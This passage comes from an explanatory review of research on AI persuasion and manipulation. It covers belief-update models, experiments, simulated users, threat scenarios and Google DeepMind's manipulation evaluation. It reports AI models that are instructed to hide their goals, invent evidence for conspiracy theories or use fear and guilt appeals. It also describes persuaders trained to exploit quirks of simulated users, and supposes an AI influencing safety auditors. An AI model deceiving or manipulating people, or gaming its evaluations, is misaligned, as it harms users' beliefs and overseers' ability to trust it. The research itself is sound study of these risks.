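Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them. In a second conversation, an AI rebutted the false claims. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

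That was an extreme case, but the averages followed the same path. In the first experiment, average belief rose from 55 to about 69, then fell to about 49. We would expect this if people respond to whatever evidence they hear, and it counts against the idea that a new false belief immediately becomes entrenched.

The correction may not have undone the whole effect, however. People who had heard only the case against their theory ended at about 43, six points lower than those who were corrected. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the correction addressed particular false claims rather than the whole theory. The correction also came within minutes, before anyone had repeated the theory to friends or based other beliefs on it.

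Belief and public behaviour also changed by different amounts. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in favour of it rose by less than 9, an increase that could have been due to chance. A rule for how private beliefs change therefore does not predict what people will share.

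The AI Trials Observatory (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, 2026) is a continually updated review of randomised trials. Velez and colleagues report its average across nine trials, in which dialogues with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD. The first experiment by Costello and colleagues found a reduction of 1.06 SD, more than twice as large. Much of that gap may arise because an effect in SDs is the change in belief divided by the spread of people's first answers. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so that spread was only about 11 points. If it had been 27 points, which is plausible for a sample that includes firm believers and firm sceptics, the same 12-point change would be 0.45 SD.

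### When people learn what the AI is for

In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers found that the right information about a source makes a large difference to how people respond to its evidence, so people do not simply respond to evidence whatever its source.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

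| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label changed nothing because it gave people no new information. At least 98% in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the purpose cut persuasion by 6.8 points, with no sign that the effect depended on whether people had supported or opposed the policy beforehand. This is how trust in a source should work under Bayes' rule, where information about the sender matters only if it changes how likely they would be to send the same message if the claim were false. But the experiment can't show which disclosed detail reduced persuasion. Some people may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the goal.

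A vaguer warning also makes AI less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 Americans that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

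The true reduction may be larger. The chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, so some of the change in the unwarned group was probably the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which a warning cannot prevent.

General trust in AI did not fall significantly after these warnings, so people apparently became more doubtful only about what the AI would tell them on a political topic. Researchers who ask only "Do you trust AI?" could miss this more specific doubt. Similarly, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report that language models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased.

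Halving the effect may still be too little. Suppose an AI always argues for one side, and each fact it finds has a probability of 3/5 of supporting that side if the side is right and 2/5 if it is wrong. A randomly chosen supporting fact would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But if the AI can search ten facts for one that supports its side, it will find one with a probability of 0.9999 if its side is right and 0.994 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of seeing one supporting fact is then 1.006, so a Bayesian who knows how the fact was chosen should barely update. Real facts differ in strength, and an AI's failure to offer strong ones is evidence against its side, so some updating is reasonable even after a warning.

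People can also recognise persuasion and still be influenced by it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher on bias, than a chatbot that discussed autumn. Their attitudes to a basic income still moved towards the persuasive chatbot's position. They gave those ratings after the conversation, so they may have noticed the chatbot's purpose too late to discount its early arguments.

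### Arguing back

A listener who distrusts a message can give it less weight, but even ignoring it completely would only leave her belief unchanged. If she also thinks of arguments against the message, she could end up further from it than she started, which is how Nyhan and Reifler explained backfire.

In the disclosure experiment, people who knew the chatbot's purpose reported arguing against it about half a point more on a seven-point scale. They did not become significantly angrier, and on average they still moved towards its position.

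People also argue back less when they think it is pointless. In Tomaino's experiments, participants discussed everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They changed their minds more when they knew they were talking to an AI, probably because they saw less point in arguing back. In earlier pilot studies, people had said that an AI's position was fixed in advance, or that it could not really hold an opinion.

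Other research found no such difference. AIhub describes a study in which an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs even when they thought it was a human expert. The findings may differ because the topics do. A conspiracy theory depends on factual claims that an AI can answer one by one, whereas a preference for morning exercise depends more on a person's willingness to defend it. *Just the facts* varied features of a debunking conversation across eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

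### People who are paid to listen

All these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money. They show how people respond to a message once they are paying attention to it, but very little about how often people pay attention. In the eight-week field experiment, where the chatbot could bring up its subject only in passing, the effect was about a tenth as large as that of one open conversation.

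Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven. Still, few people seem to seek out political conversations with AI. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

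The size of the effect may also depend on who signs up. When Velez and colleagues tested their models on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, one conversation about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with a DeepSeek model and 0.82 SD with a Claude model. Among the voters in their main study, the open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a forecast based on the Prolific results would have started from an effect about twice as large.

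Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of the largest effects, but it is weaker evidence against small ones, since a shift of one or two percentage points would be hard to notice among everything else that influences an election.

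Paid studies also don't show how trust affects who listens to AI. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Outside a study, people who distrust chatbots can avoid them, so the remaining audience would include a larger share of both trusting people and frequent users. Because these two differences have opposite effects, a forecast based on paid studies could overestimate or underestimate how much people change their minds.

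## What happens in simulations when the simulated person follows a different rule?

The same recommendations can win over a simulated user, bore her or drive her away, depending on the update rule she follows. Researchers simulate users for reasons of cost, speed and ethics, but also because training an AI system takes more conversations than volunteers can supply. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that simulation spares people from dealing with half-trained models. Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations with people, but used 7,290 simulated ones in a single comparison.

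### Content that attracts and content that repels

Recommender systems choose what people see on video sites, in online shops and on social media. Researchers were simulating the users of these systems before chatbots became common, often with formulas simple enough to work through by hand.

Dean and Morgenstern describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content, and describe each item in the same way. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives her affinity for the item, which runs from −1 to 1. After she has seen it, her preferences become

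old preferences + step size × affinity × item

rescaled so that the list always has a length of 1.

Suppose the two features are politics and sport. A user with preferences of (0.6, 0.8) likes both but prefers sport. The system shows her a purely political video, (1, 0), and the step size is 0.5.

1. Her affinity for the video is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.
2. The video pushes her by 0.5 × 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0).
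3. Adding this to her old preferences gives (0.9, 0.8), which has a length of 1.20.
4. Dividing by 1.20 gives her new preferences, (0.75, 0.66).

A second user starts at (−0.6, 0.8), so she dislikes politics as much as the first user likes it. Her affinity is −0.6, the push is (−0.3, 0), and she ends at (−0.75, 0.66), which means the video has made her dislike politics more. Dean and Morgenstern's version of biased assimilation has this backfire effect built in, so anyone who uses their formula assumes an effect that experiments on people have rarely found.

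Each further political video multiplies the ratio of a user's politics score to her sport score by 1.5, so the ratio never changes sign. After five videos, the first user's affinity is 0.98 and the second's is −0.98.

Maximising engagement is therefore very easy in this model. The system only has to find an item the user likes a little and show it to her forever. With the first user, this would lose a total of about 0.92 in affinity compared with making a perfect recommendation every time. That is less than the value of one perfect recommendation, however long the system runs.

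The system can draw each user towards a different item, so the population doesn't have to split into two camps. But users with roughly similar tastes all converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety mode collapse.

They therefore also design a recommender that tries to leave people's tastes as they were. Always showing a user the item closest to her taste doesn't achieve this, because her taste still moves the remaining distance to that item. Choosing at random among items on different sides of her taste can work, provided the system chooses each with the right probability and she becomes less sensitive to recommendations over time.

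### Users who get used to things, or bored

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers often choose such formulas without saying which psychological effect they represent. They wrote formulas for three well-known effects and tested each with the same set of recommenders.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more the more often we encounter them. In the formula, each item moves the user a fixed fraction of the way towards it, even if she dislikes it. If the fraction is 0.1, one political video moves the user who dislikes politics from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.44, 0.72). After five she slightly likes politics, whereas the same five videos made her hate it under Dean and Morgenstern's rule.

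Operant conditioning is learning from rewards and disappointments. In the formula, the user compares each item with what she expects based on recent ones. She moves towards the item if it is better than she expected and away from it if it is worse. When the recommender always picks her favourite, she likes it more and more until her expectations catch up. Then a small disappointment lowers her rating, which disappoints her further, and her interest collapses almost to zero before the cycle begins again.

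Hedonic adaptation is the return to a usual level of enjoyment after a change. The formula moves the user slightly back towards a fixed baseline at every step, whatever she sees.

Curmei and colleagues did not work out the best policy for each rule, but the formulas suggest the answers in the last column.

| Rule | If the system keeps showing one item | To maximise engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
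| Liked items attract, disliked items repel | She ends up fully for it or fully against it, depending on where she started | Repeat anything she already likes a little |
| Mere exposure | She comes to like it, whatever she thought at first | Repeat one item, even one she dislikes |
| Operant conditioning | Her interest rises, collapses and recovers | Avoid repetition and keep exceeding her expectations |
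| Hedonic adaptation | She returns to her baseline | Match her baseline, since trying to change her taste is wasted effort |

Two of these formulas resemble rules from the experiments on beliefs. Hedonic adaptation is a form of decay. Mere exposure has the same form as the contraction rule, which described people's reactions to an AI's guesses about strangers' ages much better than a Bayesian formula did. But a taste for sport is not a belief about a fact, and the evidence that Curmei and colleagues review comes from short experiments. In one, each extra showing of an invented product raised people's ratings of its shape by about 0.2 points out of 7. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

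Curmei and colleagues did not test their formulas on data from a real recommender, and they know of no psychological evidence for the cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. They use implausible predictions as a reason to revise a formula, which seems sensible. They also note that audits of real platforms have not found the strong extremism that many theoretical models predict.

The choice of rule also affects which system looks best. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's taste has just moved, which keeps pushing it further that way. This recommender does worse than a standard one for users whose tastes never change, but it does better on both engagement and variety for mere-exposure users, because it leads them through one taste after another. A company that tracked only those two measures would prefer the system that manipulated its users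 more.

Simulated populations can polarise without any backfire. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), the modelled people are drawn towards whatever the recommender system shows them. The system can still drive them apart if it mostly repeats what has worked before and seldom tries anything new, because it then shows different people different things. Starnini and colleagues list movement away from others' opinions, biased assimilation and selection by algorithms as separate routes to polarisation. A simulation that reproduces a polarised public is therefore only weak evidence that people follow its update rule.

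### A simulated society and its propagandists

*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates 10 AIs and 20 humans who send one another messages on something like a video platform. Each agent, human or AI, is a small neural network whose belief is a whole number from 0 to 9, representing a position on a contentious issue. In the propaganda runs, the AIs all hold belief 0 and never change it. They also post twice as often as the humans, adapt their messages faster, and have an advantage in the recommendations.

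Each simulated human gives every other agent a belief weight, a form of source trust that determines how strongly that agent's messages affect her. She also adopts beliefs close to her own more readily than distant ones. The researchers tested the same propaganda under four rules for how the weights change.

| How belief weights change | Humans who end up with belief 0 |
| --- | --- |
| They never change | 72% |
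| They tend to continue their earlier changes | 68% |
| They rise for agents who are more successful | 35% |
| They change at random | 22% |

The rule for the weights had little effect on how many views the AIs received. It mainly affected what people believed after watching. With fixed weights, a human who starts out trusting a propagandist trusts it forever. When humans also ignored half of the other agents, the share who adopted the extreme belief rose to 85%.

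With 100 AIs and 200 humans, the propaganda almost stopped working, apparently because each human learned from many more sources. Only about 12% of the humans held belief 0, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Bossens and colleagues present the simulation as a way to explore plausible mechanisms, not as conclusive evidence about people. The percentages show that a researcher can more than triple the apparent power of propaganda by changing an assumption about trust that nobody has measured, but they are no use as forecasts.

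### Language models as stand-ins for people

Chatbots persuade with sentences, and a formula for whole numbers or lists of preferences can't take sentences as input. Many researchers now have a language model play the person being persuaded. In June 2026, Moore and colleagues reported using a platform called PersuasionTrace to test whether a model in this role changes its mind as people do. In the platform's standard version, GPT-5 argued against a person's view of a proposition over four turns, and after every message the person reported how much they agreed with the proposition.

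The researchers sorted people's belief reports into two clusters. In one, 44 people hardly moved, ending on average 0.04 closer to the AI's side on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, 40 people shifted a lot early, then partly moved back, ending on average 0.44 closer. The average over both clusters is about 0.23, so a simulated user tuned to that average would resemble very few participants. Satiation could explain why the second group moved early, but none of the four rules in its simple form explains why they moved back.

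But the clusters may not be two kinds of people. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Moore and colleagues say that these two differ mainly in how far people moved overall. They would need more data to distinguish finer patterns.

They then built three simulated targets. The first was a language model simply told to play a person. The second received a description of how a person's beliefs on the topic might be connected, but no method for updating them. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of the others. For example, a belief that short videos reduce attention span supports the claim that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims, the network adjusts the linked beliefs, and the language model writes a reply that fits the updated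 beliefs.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations of each kind, together with the belief reports, and rated how human they looked on a scale from 0 to 100. The Bayesian network averaged 81, real people 80, and the other two targets about 64 each.

This score measures whether a conversation and its belief reports look human to a language model, not whether the simulated person ends up believing what a real one would. The network scored slightly higher than real people, which wouldn't have happened if the score measured accuracy.

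Moore and colleagues tested prediction separately, with 76 people and a single proposition. They gave each simulated person the starting beliefs of a real person, then compared its final beliefs with those of a different real person who had similar starting beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian network and 0.145 for the plain language model, a difference of about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Using one real person to predict another gave an error of 0.151. The simulations' lower error is probably not impressive, because random variation in any individual's answers makes them a poor guide to someone else's. Moore and colleagues treat the network's small advantage over the language model as a pilot result.

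The plain language model's faults are clearer with a bad persuader. Moore and colleagues tested a "naive" persuader that repeated one sentence every turn, stating that the proposition was true or that it was false. This persuader shifted the plain model's belief more than GPT-5 did, counting movement in either direction, but shifted the Bayesian network's belief less. In one extreme case, about internet censorship, the repeated sentence moved the plain model's belief by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01.

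Language models can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. The target that had information about how beliefs were connected, but no method for updating them, started with a belief of 0.01 that felons should regain the vote and rose to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued for it. When the target started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, it stayed there. This asymmetry came from the language model standing in for a person, but a researcher who saw only these results might conclude that AI can persuade people to support voting rights for felons but not to oppose them.

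Faults like these change which AI looks dangerous. Moore and colleagues ranked the naive persuader, which repeats one sentence, against five leading models. It came last when the target was the Bayesian network, second when the target was the plain language model, and first with the remaining target. They had no ranking from real people for comparison, but if repeating one sentence beats every leading model, the test is surely measuring something other than persuasion.

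### When the target is supposed to be rational

Some researchers want a simulated target that reasons well, so that a persuader can succeed only by supplying the right information. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based such a test on the theory of the prosecutor and the judge. One language model argues for a claim, and another, standing in for a Bayesian, chooses one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support.

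The results depended heavily on which model was the listener. After a single message from the same persuader, DeepSeek-R1, support rose by 0.23 points when the listener was a small Llama model, 0.71 when it was a Qwen model and 1.48 when it was a Mistral model. If all three had followed Bayes' rule from the same starting point and with the same assumptions about the persuader, the gains would have been equal. A persuader can't shift the average belief of a Bayesian who understands the persuader's strategy, so gains as large as Mistral's may mean that the listener accepted the persuader's claims at face value. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are imperfect Bayesians.

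A small model also practised persuading the Llama listener, with a reward for each gain in support, and its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain also rose with the Mistral listener, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, and slightly with Qwen, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. Whether it would persuade people better is unknown, because the 45 human participants only read transcripts and judged whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable.

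A persuader's success with a rational target can be a poor guide to its success with people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the persuader has to reveal some facts about three policies and withhold others. The target was a bot that changed its choice only if the new facts made another policy better by the bot's values. When persuaders had to find out the bot's information and preferences, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 6% of the time and humans 29%. The bot answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and o3 tended to reveal facts without first asking enough questions.

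When people took the bot's place, o3 did better than the human persuaders, although its lead was clear only when persuaders could see what the target knew and valued. It also did better when targets used their own values and the researchers measured their real beliefs. People may respond to rhetoric that the bot ignored, or volunteer information. A developer who had tested o3 only on the bot might have concluded that it was a poor persuader unless it could see what its target knew and valued.

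### Learning the simulator instead of the person

The risk grows when developers use the simulated user for training as well as testing. Training reinforces rewarded behavior, so if repeating a sentence changes the simulated user's belief, the persuader will learn to repeat sentences. Its score will then rise whether or not it has become any better at persuading people. A developer who takes that score as evidence that people are easy to persuade is reasoning in a circle, because the persuader succeeded by exploiting an update rule that the developer put into the simulation.

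The best evidence on this question comes from training assistants to be helpful. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. For one copy, the simulated user was a language model told to act like a user. For another, it was a model trained on messages that real people had written to chatbots. The first copy's scores from its simulated user rose steadily, but 283 people comparing the assistants preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. They preferred the second copy to the original 58% of the time. Moore and colleagues, who built the Bayesian-network target, list the equivalent test for persuaders as future work.

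More capable language models may not solve the problem. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, larger user simulators produced better assistants when they were trained on real messages, but not when they were role-playing models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that a model's general ability did not reliably make its simulation more faithful. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulations estimate an assistant's performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

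In the same way, a recommender that is safe under one rule may be unsafe under another. Dean and Morgenstern's second design rewards a recommender for leaving people's tastes unchanged. Under their rule, it would earn a perfect score by showing a user only the exact opposite of what she likes, because each disliked item pushes her back towards her existing taste. If she actually follows the mere-exposure rule with a fraction of 0.1, seven such items are enough to reverse her taste.

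The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a developer requires that it never raise a simulated user's belief in some claim from 0.20 to above 0.40. If the user satiates as in the example at the start, her belief stops at 0.36 and the chatbot passes the test no matter how many messages it sends, even though thirty of those messages would leave a Bayesian almost certain of the claim. A simulated user who backfires would instead make the chatbot seem unable to persuade anyone who disagreed with it, although most real opponents move a little towards an argument.

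Developers can catch some of these failures with little effort by testing a system on simulated users it was not trained with. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with a simulated user trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that user did well with the role-playing models. But such tests will miss a fault that all the simulated users share, such as being too agreeable. Even a simulated user trained on real messages is based on what people write to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe afterwards.

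## Which threats from AI influence depend on which rule?

The six threats below range from public campaigns to private advice. In each, somebody's belief or taste changes at some point, but the threats depend on different update rules.

### Open persuasion of the public

A campaign or a government could use chatbots to argue openly for a candidate or a policy. This only requires parallel updating, in which voters on both sides move a little towards the arguments they hear. The evidence for parallel updating is strong, at least for a single message or conversation. Under biased assimilation, the campaign would mainly strengthen its own supporters' views, and under backfire it would drive opponents further away.

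Satiation hardly matters for an election campaign, because one conversation with each voter may be enough. Decay matters more, because less than half the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A campaign would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before they vote.

### An assistant that quietly takes sides

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the wider worry that a company could steer millions of users by changing its assistant's instructions. To go unnoticed, the persuasion would have to come in brief remarks, so the threat depends on small effects that last and add up over months.

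There is little evidence that the effects of covert persuasion build up over time. Eight weeks of it from a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 SD with no visible build-up, though the dose was too small to show whether people had satiated, meaning that later remarks affected them less than earlier ones. The effect over a year would depend on the update rule. The following estimates assume the chatbot made its case equally often every week. Without satiation or decay, the effect would reach 0.22 SD after a year, more than half that of one open conversation. With decay of 16% a week, it would level off at about 0.045 SD. If nothing decayed but each week's remarks had half the effect of the previous week's, it would stay at about 0.034 SD.

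Users can pick up a bias from an assistant even if nobody has given it secret instructions. Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's own biases could eventually become ours. Outsiders can also try to influence what an assistant tells people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips.

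Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and notice when its answers become more political. This safeguard would work whichever rule users follow to update their beliefs.

### Agreement that hardens a user's own false belief

A chatbot that agrees with its user can make her certain of something false without anyone intending it. This only happens if she treats each agreeing reply as new evidence, as the naive user does in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. Several experiments support parts of this assumption. People gave too much weight to weak evidence in the card experiments, became more confident when a chatbot confirmed their guesses about number rules, and did little to discount a persuasive chatbot until someone told them its purpose.

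Satiation would remove the danger in the simulation. The naive user starts at 0.50, and if each agreeing message had half the weight of the one before, all of them together would count for less than two messages at full strength, so her belief could never rise past 0.69. The chat logs of people who had delusional episodes suggest that not everyone satiates like this.

The backfire effect would not protect her, because the chatbot never contradicts her. Biased assimilation makes the threat worse, because she would discount her friends' warnings.

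### Flooding the public

Someone could use AI to run thousands of accounts that post about a political issue, hoping to divide people or leave them unsure what to believe.

If both sides see the same posts, people who update in parallel will all move the same way, so dividing the two sides requires backfire or strong signals about which group holds which view. The best evidence of backfire is the month-long experiment with Twitter bots, which found a clear effect only among Republicans. But a sender who shows each side different posts can divide them under almost any updating rule, including Bayes' rule.

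Flooding can confuse people even if they believe none of the false posts. Suppose a reader thinks honest reports are right 80% of the time, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 4. She then finds out that half of what she reads comes from accounts that post true and false claims at random, and she can't tell which half. Any one report is now right only 65% of the time, so its likelihood ratio falls to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Under Bayes' rule, she should now learn much less from honest journalists. Whether real floods reduce trust this much is largely unknown.

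Satiation limits how far one persistent persuader can move someone, but it protects much less against many sources or a stream of new arguments. In the running example, a single sender whose messages lose half their weight each time can raise a person's belief from 0.20 to 0.36 at most. If five senders make the same case and the person tires of each one separately, their messages can together carry almost as much weight as ten full-strength messages, enough to raise her belief to 0.94. One sender with five unrelated arguments could do the same if the person tires of each argument separately and not of the sender. But if she tires of the claim itself, five senders can't raise her belief any further than one can.

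Existing experiments don't show what people tire of. Cacioppo and Petty repeated one message. In the comparison with expert persuaders, new claims from the same AI kept adding to its effect, but by less and less. A Bayesian who knew that one operator ran all five accounts would count them as one source, so the operator has a reason to hide the connection.

### Slow drift of tastes

A system that ranks videos or posts could gradually change what people like. This threat depends on a rule such as mere exposure, under which the effects of each item add up. The evidence for it comes from short experiments, which provide very little evidence about the effects of years of use.

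As with the simulated users, the choice of rule can reverse the conclusion. The same ranked content could do lasting harm under another rule but not under hedonic adaptation, which would undo any change. Researchers should therefore treat any confident forecast of this threat as dependent on the rule it assumes.

### A few people whose decisions matter

An AI system, or whoever controls it, could try to influence a few officials, executives or safety auditors. One update may be enough if the person is close to the threshold for a decision, like the judge who convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. Over a longer period, the threat depends on trust growing with use, so that later advice has more effect.

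Nobody has tested this for months on people with real responsibility, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Policy professionals who read an article in favour of a flat tax changed their views only about half as much as ordinary online participants, but people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for five days became more willing to follow it. Satiation may offer little protection, because an adviser constantly deals with new questions. Biased assimilation would help a decision-maker resist advice that contradicts her firm views, but not advice that supports them.

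Average effects are also a poor guide to what one particular person will do, as the experiment on guessing ages from photographs showed.

| Threat | What it needs | Evidence for that | If people follow another rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open mass persuasion | Parallel updating, so that opponents move too | Strong for one message or conversation | Under backfire, the campaign hardens its opponents |
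| Covert steering by an assistant | Small effects that add up and last | Weak, with no build-up visible in eight weeks | Under satiation or decay, the effect stays small |
| Validation of a false belief | A user who counts each agreeing reply as new evidence | Moderate for short tasks, indirect for delusions | Under satiation, her confidence stops well short of certainty |
| Flooding | Backfire or group signals to divide people, or falling source trust to confuse them | Weak for backfire, little tested for confusion | Under parallel updating, shared posts move both sides the same way |
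| Drift of tastes | Repeated exposure that keeps pulling tastes towards the content | Weak, from short experiments | Under hedonic adaptation, tastes return to their baseline |
| Influence on a few decision-makers | One update near a decision, or trust that grows with use | No long-term tests | Under biased assimilation, firm opponents resist but flattery still works |

### If backfire were common

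If backfire were common, a chatbot that argued against people's views would strengthen those views, so propagandists could win over only people who already leaned their way. But corrections would also strengthen false beliefs, and fact-checkers would often do better to stay silent. A manipulator could still get around backfire by posing as an enemy and arguing for the opposite of what he wanted people to believe.

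Manipulation and correction both work because backfire is rare. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, and when it had raised belief, a correction minutes later brought it below its starting level.

People's openness to argument therefore helps whoever reaches them. Even a persuasive correction can achieve little if most people who heard the false claim never hear the correction.

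### Reach, exposure and effect

To estimate the effect on a whole population, a forecaster has to multiply how many people use a system, what share of them encounter the message, and how much it changes their minds. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 20 million of a country's 50 million adults use an assistant, 10% of those users have a conversation in which it argues for a policy, and one such conversation wins over a net 2 in every 100 people:

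20,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 40,000 people

That is 0.08% of adults. Suppose each exposed user has ten such conversations. If the effects add up fully, the assistant wins over 400,000 people, or 0.8% of adults, which could decide a close referendum. If each conversation has half the effect of the one before, it wins over just under 80,000.

The choice of update rule changes the result by a factor of five, as would raising the share of users who encounter the message from 10% to 50%. Laboratory experiments usually show the message to every participant, so they can measure only its effect on people who encounter it.

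### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published an evaluation of that kind for its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy studies, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.

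About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with the model for at least five turns while it argued for one option. With about half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. With the others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or risking part of a bonus.

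The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The first number in each cell is for the model with instructions to manipulate, and the second is for the model with only a hidden goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the model's side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
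| Already leaned that way and became much surer | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The ratio of 1.83 means that 46% of people who had opposed the model's position on a policy switched sides, compared with 31% of those who read cards. The donations in public policy, the requests for an adviser in finance and most of the health results are compatible with no difference.

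Some of the contrast between domains comes from the cards. The manipulative model made people who already leaned its way much surer less often in finance (49%) than in health (59%). The ratio is still higher in finance (4.76, compared with 1.04 in health) because the cards alone did this for only 17% of people in finance, compared with 58% in health. The cards were also one-sided, so the ratios do not measure the effect of a conversation against no message.

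More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In public policy, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and 8.8% when not, yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and they rely on a language model to identify the techniques. It matched ordinary people's judgments in just 57% of a set of mostly difficult cases.

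Akbulut and colleagues counted a person as having changed her mind only if she crossed 50, which builds in assumptions about updating. In Bayesian terms, someone who starts at 45 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 1.2 to cross, while someone who starts at 5 needs a ratio of more than 19. A chatbot could move every opponent from 20 to 45 and the score would still be zero. The score also can't reveal backfire, because a person who moved away from the model's position counts the same as one who did not move.

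The participants who became surer provide some evidence about validation, because the model was arguing for the view they already leaned towards. But each person had only one session, so a researcher estimating the effect of a hundred would have to choose a rule for satiation and decay.

### When does manipulation count as dangerous?

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks that define when a model's abilities become dangerous. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for manipulation to its framework, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the definition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

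The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes the risk as misuse of highly manipulative models that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Before Google first releases a frontier model outside the company, it runs early-warning tests to estimate how close the model is to each critical level. If the model reaches one, Google has to judge whether its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and may consider whether similar models are already available elsewhere. The April 2026 update added lower warning levels for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

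Words like "systematically" and "substantially" don't specify which update rule applies. A conversation that moves people 10 points might count as substantial in a test but trivial over a year if most of the effect fades within months. An assistant whose single remarks have almost no effect could be dangerous if those effects accumulate. A developer therefore needs to state which update rule it uses to relate its test results to large-scale harm.

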